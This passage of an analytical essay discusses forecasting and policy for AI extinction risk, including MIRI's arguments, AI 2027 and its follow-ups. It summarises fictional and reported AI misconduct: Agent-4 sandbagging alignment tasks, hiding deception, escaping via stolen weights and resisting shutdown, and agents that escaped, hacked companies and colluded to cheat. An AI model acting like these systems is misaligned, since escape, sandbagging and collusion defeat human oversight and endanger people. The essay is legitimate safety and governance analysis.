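That number means little on its own, so the researchers divided it by the largest possible value, which is the information a forecaster would gain by learning whether extinction will happen. This maximum equals the forecaster's present uncertainty (the entropy of *U*), which is 0.469 bits for a forecast of 10%. The event in the example scores 0.064 / 0.469, or 13.6% of the maximum. Dividing by the maximum also lets the researchers compare people who start from very different estimates. In this study, the superforecasters on average put the risk of extinction at 0.25%, and the experts put it at 17%.

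The table gives the average scores for the superforecasters' five most informative questions and for the two that the experts rated highest.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems unintentionally kill over a million people, and the world's response doesn't noticeably reduce the danger | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
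| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers have to shut down an expensive AI system that seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Spending on AI is high, alignment looks very difficult, and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
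| No AI system is both generally capable and apparently aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The superforecasters found concrete harm most informative. The experts gave more weight to whether anyone had solved alignment, and they rated the pathogen question near the bottom.

The exact order of the questions is unreliable because single respondents had a huge influence on it. One superforecaster gave the event in the second row only a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That event therefore accounted for half of this person's total extinction risk, which produces a score of 25%. The other seven respondents' scores averaged about 0.5%. The top question also ranked first because of one strong opinion. McCaslin and colleagues kept the outliers in the averages because one unusual view in a small group may represent a real faction in a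 larger one. That is fair, but eight people are too few to show how large the faction is. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

The researchers also gave the superforecasters ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets, to test whether the interviews had produced better questions than the ones people already forecast. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times more informative than the popular ones (p = 0.025). The ratio was eleven for later dates, but there were so few questions that the difference could have been due to chance.

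The ninefold figure is less impressive than it sounds. Popular questions are easy to beat, since people forecast them for fun or because the events matter in themselves, and two of the ten (on chess and on films) scored practically zero. Most of the interview questions had already been selected for high scores, partly by the same eight people. The comparison also leaves out the experts, who ranked one popular question, on when machines will match human intelligence, third out of the 13 they rated. The study is decent evidence that people can find more informative questions by looking for them, but how much more informative is still unclear.

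Scoring events one at a time isn't enough to build a whole tree, because two events may carry some of the same information. Seven of the superforecasters considered four high-scoring events together and gave a forecast for each of the 16 combinations. On average, they would be 10.7 times as worried as before if all four happened and 0.3 times as worried if none did. By then, one of them had already raised a baseline estimate of extinction from 1% to 4.2%, a bigger change than most events in the study were expected to cause. The increase was perhaps due to recent news or just to thinking through the scenarios.

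Forecasters also found the task hard. Their first answers often made an event and extinction together more likely than extinction alone, which is impossible. There is little evidence that anyone can forecast accurately several decades ahead, with or without conditions. In 2030, researchers can make the first real check of whether the forecasters changed their minds as much as they had expected to.

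### Indicators and levers

An event can be very informative about a risk without affecting it. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the events in their trees to be causes, and they didn't ask the interviewees whether the events were. Their scores therefore identify indicators of the risk. A decision-maker needs to find decisions that change the risk, and a high score doesn't show that an event is one of them.

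In the last row of the table above, for example, the superforecasters on average thought extinction would be *less* likely if nobody had built an aligned, generally capable AI system by 2070. They had probably reasoned that in such a world nobody would have built a generally capable system at all, aligned or not. Their forecast therefore doesn't show that sabotaging alignment research would make people safer.

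A warning shot, a recoverable failure that shows people a larger danger ahead, is a harder case. The experts' answers implied that extinction was more than twice as likely with a warning shot as without one. Will Aldred, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, found this surprising. A warning shot suggests that AI is dangerous, but it might also lower the risk by frightening companies and governments into acting. A single conditional forecast combines the two effects, and nobody can separate them from the number alone.

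A conditional forecast can even make the safer choice look more dangerous. In the invented example, slowing down cuts the risk from 16.4% to 9.4% for managers who have seen no signs either way and still put the chance of misalignment at 30%. But suppose that the managers slow down mainly when they see worrying signs, so that they do it in 80% of cases where the system is misaligned and in 10% of cases where it isn't. Misaligned systems then make up 77% of the slowdowns but only 9% of the cases in which the managers go ahead. A well-informed forecaster would correctly put the risk at 13.2% if the company slows down and at 6.2% if it goes ahead, which could be misread as showing that slowing down doubles the risk. These forecasts help an outside observer predict what will happen to the company, but managers who have seen no signs need the first pair of figures to decide what to do.

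Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, makes the same point with an American election. A bad economy in 2027 might be more likely if the Democrats win in 2026, but only because an already bad economy had turned voters against a Republican president. The forecast wouldn't show whether voting for Democrats harms the economy.

Researchers at the institute told Alexander that a forecaster could get closer to the causal answer by combining many conditional forecasts. The forecaster adds other facts, such as the earlier state of the economy or a war, and checks whether the election still makes a difference when those facts are the same. Ten yes-or-no facts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. No human panel would work through them all, but AI forecasters could, and on ordinary questions they now equal or beat the best people. About a year earlier, though, the institute had found AI models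 significantly worse at conditional questions. The institute is measuring how well the models handle causes with *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change exactly one thing and watch what happens. They can't do that in the real world, and there the method also depends on someone having thought of the right facts to include.

Much of the Forecasting Research Institute's later work still uses conditions that nobody can simply choose. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts estimated in mid-2026 the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10% of the world's people by 2050. The median was 1% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The difference is a reason to care about the speed of progress, but a government can't use it to predict what would happen if it slowed progress in a particular way. *Automating Catastrophic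 Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a similar exercise with four leading AI models as the forecasters. When each model assumed faster progress over the next six months (its own 75th-percentile outcome), the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. The institute has also begun collecting AI models' forecasts conditional on policies, though it calls these preliminary.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports how likely 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters thought it was that people would cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028, either deliberately or by accident. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI made half of all non-experts able to synthesise influenza. It fell back to 0.4% if, in that same situation, AI companies also protected their models against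 users who try to get round the safeguards and the law made sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders.

The experts thus thought the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The last two forecasts assume the same AI capability, so comparing them is much closer to a branch point than anything in the conditional trees. The comparison is still only opinion, and the same experts were poor judges of AI progress. Most of them thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

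Indicators still have a place in planning, because people need to know when to act. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that planners agree on triggers in advance and tie them to things anyone can observe. For example, if AI systems automate more than half of AI research, planners should revise any scenario that assumes a long wait for AGI. A trigger can be useful even if the event itself doesn't cause anything. The review also recommends that forecasters ask about levers, for instance how the expected date of AGI would change under different investment or diplomatic strategies.

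### Writing out a future in which the policy works

Forecasters can only judge the policies they are given, and many proposals are too vague to judge. The AI Futures Project, the group led by Kokotajlo that wrote *AI 2027*, has suggested a test called scenario scrutiny, which needs no probabilities. People write out, step by step, a plausible future in which a policy succeeds. They do this to find the weak points in one plan rather than to explore many futures.

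The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether everyone in the story is already doing what best serves their own interests. If a company or government could gain by undermining the plan, the writer has to let it try or explain why it doesn't. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) describes six kinds of weakness that this can expose:

- Some proposals are little more than an appeal to values that nobody opposes. People who call for "democratic, multinational" development of AGI may find, when they try to write the story, that they have no idea what it would involve.
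- Others depend on a bad analogy. Retraining may have helped workers through earlier waves of automation, but an AI system that can do all knowledge work might soon take the new jobs too.
- A plan may stop too early. Many people want the US to beat China to AGI, but few have worked out what it would do with a one-year lead.
- A plan may rest on a hidden optimistic assumption, often that someone will ignore their incentives. Two countries that sign an AI treaty while racing each other will probably both look for ways out of it.
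- Parts of a plan may be inconsistent with each other or with what the author expects to happen.
- A policy may miss the main problem. In *AI 2027*, an American company must decide whether to keep using an AI system that may be misaligned while a Chinese rival is two months behind. A law that makes developers pay for the harm they cause would be little help at that moment.

Supporters of liability laws can answer the last of these. They may be more worried about criminals misusing AI in a future where courts still work and a company would rather prevent the damage than pay for it. The AI Futures Project accepts this, and agrees that a modest policy doesn't have to solve everything. It asks the policy's supporters to write a scenario in which the policy matters, then consider how likely that scenario is and how far they had to depart from their usual expectations to write it. Adjusting for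 the scenario's likelihood is the same correction as multiplying by 0.4 in the company example.

Writing one scenario changed what the project's writers wanted governments to do now. In the scenario, the US and China agree to pause AI development before either has a "superhuman coder", an AI system that outperforms the best human programmers. While drafting it, the writers noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder to reach if neither country could check that the other was keeping it, and that much of the technology for checking did not exist. So they added a crash programme to an earlier part of the story, calling it "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" after the American effort to develop COVID-19 vaccines quickly.

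In the company example, slowing down was the better choice only while the rival added less than 0.12 to the risk. If two countries agree to pause and each can verify that the other has stopped, the added risk should be small. Without verification, each has to allow for a secret project on the other side, which could easily add more than 0.12 and make the pause worse than no pause. So whether a pause is a good idea in, say, 2029 may depend on what governments spent on verification several years before. A list of policy proposals would show "agree on a pause" and "fund verification research" as separate items, and a government could easily put off the research because it seems duller.

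The American think tank IFP reached a similar conclusion in 2026. It recommended that the US use its talks with China on AI to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. It presented both as ways to keep the option of cooperation open, so a government can support them before deciding whether it wants an agreement.

In the finished scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project. Giving both dates shows readers what the plan is supposed to achieve, although the writers chose the length of the delay.

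The project acknowledges four drawbacks of writing policies out in this way. A story follows one path, and it is awkward to write that something happens "with 38% probability", so readers can't tell which details the writers are sure of or which ones the plan depends on, and may end up arguing about trivia. A scenario also takes much longer to read than a list of principles, which is a problem for busy officials. Being concrete can make writers more confident even when they are still confused about the parts they glossed over. The project thinks the biggest danger may be anchoring on one story, since people tend to think an event more likely when they can easily imagine it. It recommends writing several scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points, and preferring policies that would work in many of them.

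A reader of the post also objected that some leaders act on ego or whim, and that anyone who assumes a government under Donald Trump will follow the national interest will be surprised. The project had partly anticipated this in a footnote that allows people in a scenario to act against their own interests as long as the writer gives the reason. That meets the objection in principle, but if a writer can explain any move by a leader's temperament, the question about incentives no longer constrains the writer much.

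The project treats the test as a minimum standard, like a blueprint that a builder needs to be considered for a contract but that isn't enough to win it. This seems right, provided that someone other than the policy's advocate also judges whether the story is plausible. A failure to write a plausible story may show only that the writer lacked imagination. The project suggests challenging the finished story with "what if" questions, such as what happens if alignment is much harder than expected, or if the head of the leading company secretly wants to be a dictator. Critics of the policy are likely to ask better questions than its supporters.

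## The view that the first failure of a superhuman AI cannot be undone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that if anyone builds superhuman AI soon, humans will almost certainly go extinct, however careful the builder is. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began in 2000 with technical research on AI safety and has focused since 2023 on policy and public communication. They made their case to general readers in their 2025 bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

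### The first critical try

Yudkowsky had already argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that failing on the first really dangerous attempt is fatal. The book develops this by dividing AI's history into two periods. "Before", AI systems can neither kill everyone nor stop people from changing their goals. "After", a superintelligence would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

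1. Developers can safely test their alignment methods only on AI systems that are too weak to take over.
2. The first system strong enough to take over is a new case, because it has a real option that no earlier system had.
3. If the methods fail on that system, nobody will be left in a position to fix them and try again.
4. The methods therefore have to work the first time, in conditions where nobody could test them.

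In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain the new case by imagining that you want to make your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town, but that wouldn't be a very good test, because abusing pretend power in front of neighbours who can throw you out is very different from ordering the army to intimidate parliament.

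Developers could try to trick an AI system into believing that it can take over, then train it not to try. But a system that falls for the trick is less capable than the one they are worried about, and a system that is told it has a weapon is in a different situation from one that has built a weapon. Developers could also try to read the system's internal states. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any inference from the laboratory to the real situation would depend on a theory of AI minds that nobody had tested in the real situation, and that the system's mind might change a great deal as it became superintelligent.

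Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a long record of success would prove that a superhuman AI is safe either. Suppose that, just after physicists discovered Newtonian mechanics, aliens had offered humanity great wealth for making an interstellar delivery at close to the speed of light, and destruction for failing. The physicists would have had many correct predictions to support their theory and only small anomalies against it, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. The delivery would still have failed, because Newton's theory is wrong at such speeds. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a real regulator could tell that humanity had to refuse. This is partly why they want humanity to back away from superintelligence entirely rather than leave it to an international coalition.

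The fact that a first failure could not be undone does not by itself make it likely. Joe Carlsmith points out in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* that your first sip from a bottle of water is also a critical try. You couldn't learn from the mistake if the water were poisoned, but it is almost certainly fine. People also landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after practising in conditions that were similar enough. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, but only with a solid understanding of what they are building, and they think AI researchers lack that understanding.

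The book's pessimism therefore depends on further claims about AI itself, which the supplement summarises in *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?* According to that summary, more intelligent systems increasingly pursue goals of their own, those goals will differ at least slightly from what anyone intended, and the differences will be enough for an AI to prefer a world without people.

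### What the story of Sable is for

The middle of the book turns these claims into a story. A fictional company, Galvanic, has an AI called Sable work on a large set of mathematics problems. Sable has developed preferences that nobody intended, and it escapes and gathers resources. A pandemic follows, and nobody survives.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know that events would go this way. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible path from among the plausible ones. Sable could have become superintelligent almost at once, but readers would have found that harder to believe. They included the details to show how many options an escaped AI would have. They are more committed to the ending, which they call their best guess at what is physically possible.

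They are also less committed to there being only one Sable. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, their best guess is that one system will cross some important boundary before the others, which they compare to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.98 new ones on average, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to about 130 after 100 generations, but at 1.02 they grow to about 7,200. They add that their argument doesn't need such a boundary, and that a story about many competing AIs would have been harder to write and full of distracting politics.

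Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers parables and fiction where they expected evidence. This is hard to dispute as a criticism of the Sable story alone. Sable behaves as it does because Yudkowsky and Soares gave it the preferences they expect a real AI to have, so the story can illustrate their claims but can't support them.

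### Why the decision to build matters most

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, most safety policies make little difference once a superintelligence exists. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they consider two policies, screening orders for synthetic DNA and making the internet much more secure. A superintelligence could get around the screening by paying a willing laboratory abroad or setting up its own. An AI able to secure the whole internet against a superintelligence would almost surely be dangerous itself. They also reject having several superintelligences police one another, because that scheme too would have to work the first time.

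The branch arithmetic from the previous section shows how much the case for safeguards depends on this pessimism. Suppose that building superintelligence carries a 95% risk of extinction, and that the best possible safeguards would cut it to 90%. The safeguards would then lower the risk by 5 percentage points, while never building superintelligence would lower it by up to 95. But someone who puts the risk at 20%, and thinks the same safeguards would halve it, would expect a reduction of 10 points from the safeguards and at most 20 from not building, so the safeguards would achieve at least half as much.

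Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, applied similar reasoning to *AI 2027*, in which the race to superintelligence either continues until AI takes over or slows down in time for people to keep control. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives a personal view and not the institute's, Harms called the "Race" ending the only realistic one and found "wildly optimistic miracles" in "Slowdown". Harms had several reasons:

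- The misaligned AI system waits in its data centre until people shut it down. Harms thinks that it would have read *AI 2027*, foreseen the shutdown and escaped as a precaution.
- Donald Trump and Xi Jinping take misalignment seriously. Harms expects leaders who are used to managing people to ask for better oversight, when what they need is a fundamentally different kind of AI.
- The US and China cooperate. Harms expects both to cheat, and if they did stop, enthusiasts would take the models to other countries.
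- Developers select the AI systems that seem safe, which can also teach a system to seem safe.

Even in the better ending, people build superintelligence after a short delay, so they never make the decision that Yudkowsky and Soares think matters. Harms does not claim that disaster is inevitable, and allows a decent chance that superintelligence is decades away. Harms also suggests that humanity will probably be safe if it reaches 2050 without handing over the planet or causing some other huge disaster.

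Much of Harms's case against the slowdown is political, and it also counts against MIRI's own remedy. If America and China can't keep an agreement to slow down, they will struggle to keep a stricter agreement to stop. Harms admits that a global moratorium, the one measure that seems likely to work, would be extremely hard to achieve.

### MIRI's four scenarios and the case for an off switch

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher (2025) compare four ways governments could respond to advanced AI and list about 400 research questions about these responses. They write on behalf of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, not the institute as a whole.

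In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, then use them, possibly for decades. In "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development worldwide. "Light-Touch" continues the present arrangement, in which private companies lead and governments interfere little. In "Threat of Sabotage", the great powers keep AI progress slow by threatening to wreck one another's projects. Barnett and Scher rate the dangers of each:

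| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Bad lock-in" means that harmful values or conditions become permanent, for instance under a stable global dictatorship. Barnett and Scher rate the halt "Mid" for this risk and acknowledge that someone could abuse an off switch for authoritarian ends. They think careful design and shared enforcement would make such abuse less likely.

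The ratings are the authors' judgements, and the comparison seems to favour the halt. The authors rate the halt as though countries had managed to carry it out, and put "difficult to implement" in a separate list of drawbacks. They rate the national project "High" for loss of control largely because they expect its attempt at alignment to fail. A fairer comparison would also count cases where countries attempt a halt and it collapses.

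Barnett and Scher mainly ask governments to build an off switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional machinery for a halt, so that they can halt AI development later if they choose. They don't ask for an immediate halt because they see too little political will for one. The machinery includes ways to track specialised chips, monitor what people use them for and enforce limits. A government could support this without sharing MIRI's fears, since the same machinery would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. The off switch has to work for a long halt as well as an emergency, because shutting down one rogue system would leave the alignment problem unsolved, and Barnett and Scher think solving it may take decades.

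MIRI's team published a model treaty in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it as one example of how countries could prohibit superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues believe that the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but that new AI methods could weaken it (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2026). MIRI's team also responds to the objection that countries outside the treaty would race ahead. It says that not every country has to join, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could detect and deter violations.

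The politics have shifted a little since then. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #185*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,337 employees of AI companies have also asked the US government to help pace AI progress, though a slower pace is far short of a halt.

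### Does anything change in kind at the threshold?

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the first system able to take over differs in kind from those before it. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, disputes this claim in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. In Barak's version of the analogy, many generations of Bobs start as interns, go on to manage other Bobs, and perhaps run a real town and then a province before anyone offers them a country. For disaster to come without warning, they would all have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak thinks people would see failures of growing size first, so if humanity still ended in disaster, it would have "had many shots and missed them all".

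Yudkowsky replied that a smooth path doesn't remove the problem, because people still have to get from a period when they can learn from failures to one when failure kills them. He argued that what worked in the first period has to keep working in the second. Another commenter couldn't imagine an AI that kills everyone only after people have failed to align it three times in a row.

A third participant showed how steady progress could produce a sudden change. Suppose an AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will act once the estimate reaches 23%. Nothing happens for 22 days, then the AI makes a full attempt. If the company can trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, it acts on day 18, when its real chance is 18%. The company will probably survive and learn something, but the risk is frightening.

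The pseudonymous writer lc argued in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* that alignment methods only have to carry over from one model to the next, not from GPT-3 directly to GPT-5.4, and that the sharp jump in capabilities Yudkowsky had warned about hadn't arrived. One reply was that danger can jump even if capability doesn't. If danger stays at zero until capability passes some level and then climbs, a run of harmless models is little evidence about the next one. Another commenter argued that Anthropic's own reports show it becoming less confident that its models are aligned, because its checks rely partly on the models being unable to hide misalignment, which is becoming less certain.

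Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had raised a related difficulty in the exchange with Barak. If AI systems learn to reliably hide their intentions well before they can take over, researchers can study only the ones that hide badly, which may differ in important ways from the ones that hide well. A co-author of Barak's paper on scheming also disagreed with Barak. As models get better at recognising tests and companies train away the misbehaviour they notice, this researcher expects the observed rate of misbehaviour to fall to zero and look like progress.

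These replies show that gradual progress doesn't guarantee a useful warning, but they don't show that alignment will fail at the threshold. Another commenter noted that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody has tested it there. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a hopeful route in which trusted AI systems align slightly more capable successors, and those align the next. But every step has to succeed, so small risks add up along the chain, as they do over repeated deployments.

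Adding up risks in this way can also mislead. In *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an imaginary dialogue, the pessimist Doomimir argues that two dozen things might change at the threshold and nobody could get them all right. The optimist Simplicia replies that 24 independent steps, each 95% likely to go well, have only a 29% chance of all succeeding. Raising that to 90% would require 99.6% at every step, which sounds absurdly high, but the steps may not be independent. Image generators, for example, had to get hands, birds and colours right, and one general method handled them all. Doomimir dismisses this objection without answering it.

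The threshold argument alone therefore does not support near-certainty of extinction. A commenter on *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's short summary of its case, thought that three years of working with near-human AI before superintelligence would make a takeover about a third as likely. Lower estimates can still be alarming. Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that it is hard to put the chance of the full nightmare in the next decade below 5 to 10%.

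Carlsmith suggests that people might avoid the threshold altogether by keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI could ever take over, and thinks they should try. But they would probably need other powerful AIs to hold each one in check, and those AIs might be able to take over together. People would then have to keep the AIs from coordinating, which looks difficult if the AIs are far more intelligent than the people watching them.

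Both sides can cite events from 2026. Kokotajlo had told Barak that progress would probably be too fast for people to catch an AI scheming against its developer and seizing its data centres before one succeeded. He allowed that repeated failures of that kind would give people several chances to learn. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Swarms of them coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. This looks much more like the growing, visible failures that Barak predicted than like perfect concealment. But the agents had no realistic chance of taking over the world, so their behaviour can't show what a system with that chance would do.

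A comment on the Doomimir dialogue suggests that a team that keeps discovering problems and then fixing them is less likely to prevent the next one, and that a team deserves some trust with a large problem if it has prevented every small one. In 2026 the developers responded after the agents had got out, which fits the pattern of fixing problems after discovering them.

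## The view that a few decisions during rapid AI progress settle the outcome

The AI Futures Project shares MIRI's fear that superhuman AI could kill everyone, but its writers think people could still prevent this by getting a few decisions right. They expect AI to speed up AI research so much that going from automated programming to superintelligence could take only about a year. Laws and public campaigns would mostly be too slow to help, so the outcome would depend on earlier preparation and on the few people in a position to act. While developing this view in several scenarios, the writers have changed their minds about which decisions matter.

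### How *AI 2027* gets to its vote

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In early 2027 its AI agents become good enough at programming to do most of the coding for its research. Each model helps build a better one, and by the autumn a model called Agent-4 is speeding up AI research about 70 times. DeepCent, a Chinese company working from a stolen OpenBrain model, is two months behind, which at that speed equals nearly twelve years of research at the human pace.

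Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and, outside a narrow range of checkable questions, could not distinguish honest answers from those that only looked honest. Agent-4 treats OpenBrain's rules much as an ambitious chief executive treats regulations, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

OpenBrain's researchers then find that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using part of its ability to do them badly. Probes of its internal states detect a lot of thinking about deception and AI takeover, some of it during unrelated work. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, but together they look bad. The safety team wants to go back to the weaker Agent-3. Someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and in October a committee of executives and government officials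 has to decide whether to do so.

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so only two of the ten voters have to change sides. The AI Futures Project notes in its summary of the story that the people who decide also stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down.

### What the vote changes, and what the writers add

If the committee continues, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins the trust of the committee, and then of most senior officials, by giving excellent advice. December 2027 is probably the last month when people could have kept control, though the economy is booming and almost everyone is optimistic. About two and a half years later, in mid-2030, AI kills nearly all humans with biological weapons.

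In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, almost everything turns out better if the committee votes to slow down, but the vote explains only part of the improvement. The table compares the two endings and lists what the better one needs besides the vote.

| Part of the story | The committee continues | The committee slows down | What else the slowdown needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | It works on, more carefully | Staff lock its shared memory, question isolated copies and shut it down | Agent-4 doesn't resist, and its copies contradict one another |
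| The next model | Agent-5, built to protect Agent-4 | Safer-1, which reasons in readable English | A readable model can still speed up research 20 times |
| Alignment | Agent-4 aligns Agent-5 to itself | Researchers have a training method that works by January 2028 | Such a method exists, and people find it within about three months |
| American rivals | They play little part | The president moves most of their computing power to OpenBrain | Their leaders agree to it |
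| China | The American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, make a secret deal | An aligned American AI makes a deal with a misaligned Chinese one | China doesn't go to war while the US pulls ahead |
| Who ends up in charge | AI systems | A committee of executives and officials | The committee uses its power well |

The vote to slow down gives researchers time to investigate, bring in outside experts and shut Agent-4 down. It has little effect on most of the conditions in the last column, and each extra condition makes the good ending less likely. Slowing down would still be the right vote if continuing almost always ends in extinction, but it would improve the odds much less than the contrast between the two endings suggests.

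Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, agreed in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the slowdown ending depends on luck in several places. The team had tried for a while to write a good ending that didn't rely on solving alignment in two or three months, but every version needed international politics they couldn't make believable. They thought the race ending was more likely, and added the slowdown ending partly to work out what success would take and partly to avoid seeming more certain than they were.

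Some of the most important decisions in *AI 2027* also get no branch. Before the vote, OpenBrain lets its models stop reasoning in English and think in "neuralese", long strings of numbers that carry more information but that people can't read. Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, treats this as the pivotal choice because researchers can no longer see whether the models are plotting. The slowdown works largely by reversing that choice. Years before any crisis, a company could decide to keep its models' reasoning readable, though it would have to accept slower progress.

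The US misses another chance after the vote. In the race ending, China offers unprecedented concessions in November 2027 in return for a pause, and most of the American public wants to negotiate. The president refuses because the US is winning. People lose control a month later, so accepting the offer might have saved them, but the scenario has no branch in which the US accepts.

Alexander also came away from the project with the impression that about ten insiders would determine whether the first superhuman AI is safe. If so, involving more people could change the outcome. Alexander suggests making companies publish their safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) so that hundreds of people could examine the plans instead of tens.

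### When the AI doesn't accept its shutdown

The first entry in the table may be the least convincing. Harms, the MIRI researcher, expected an AI like Agent-4 to escape before anyone could shut it down. Agent-4 might have stayed because its skills are uneven, excellent at research but poor at office politics. But Kokotajlo has since conceded that Agent-4 being shut down without a fight is a flaw in the slowdown ending. He did so in a commentary on the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up by a guest author in which Agent-4 fights back.

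The follow-up also changes a second major assumption, so it cannot isolate the effect of the first change. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. It also makes alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent and AI persuasion more important.

In this version, Agent-4 foresees that OpenBrain may catch it. It handles much of the company's cybersecurity, so when Chinese hackers next try to steal a model, it lets them take a copy of itself and hides the evidence. The researchers' memo leaks, and government tests suggest that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned. OpenBrain shuts it down on the president's orders.

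By then the stolen copy is cooperating with DeepCent's own misaligned model. China later freezes its copy too, but Agent-4 has already escaped to other servers. It then publishes its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that any government with enough computing power can run it. More than a dozen countries do, hoping to keep up with the US, and some put it in charge of their weapons. The two misaligned AIs estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, so they instead negotiate a secret settlement with the best American model, which is aligned. The settlement gives them three-quarters of space and leaves Earth to people. It comes with an arms-control treaty, and enforcing that at first means switching off about 90% of the world's AI computing power.

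The same decision therefore achieves much less. The shutdown still deprives Agent-4 of OpenBrain's machines, and humanity survives and prospers, but it no longer removes the threat because the important copy is somewhere else. Acting a month earlier might have helped more, and so might never giving Agent-4 work on the company's security. OpenBrain also gives it that work in *AI 2027*, before the story branches.

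The ending is also hard to classify because people do very well in it, with peace and rising wealth, but permanently lose most of the universe they might have reached. Under Bostrom's or Ord's definition, that loss could count as an existential catastrophe, even though most of the people living through it wouldn't notice it.

### Plan A

By 2026 the AI Futures Project had concluded that people needed a better option than either choice in OpenBrain's vote. Its *AI 2040*, by six writers including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt, recommends a policy called Plan A. The plan starts with a deal between the US and China in 2029, and other countries join later.

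Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, sets out how the first year works. The owners of large data centres, and the factories that supply their chips, declare what they have bought and sold. Each country sends inspectors to the other, and by the end of the year each is confident that its rival is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. Companies pause all new training but keep running the models they already have. Research starts again in 2030 under four principles:

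- **Buy time.** Countries slow AI development whenever they need to in order to be confident that it is safe.
- **Total research transparency.** Companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, while customers' conversations stay private. Rivals and auditors can then spot a dangerous method, or a model that someone has trained to be secretly loyal to one person.
- **Diffuse AI broadly.** Because nobody can hoard discoveries or race ahead, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.
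- **Reversibility.** If the deal collapses, the world should return to roughly where it was before the deal.

The fourth principle addresses a danger of a pause, which Kokotajlo explains in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The world's stock of computing power keeps growing while companies hold back. If the deal broke down after several years, they could restart the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, and AI would improve faster than without the deal.

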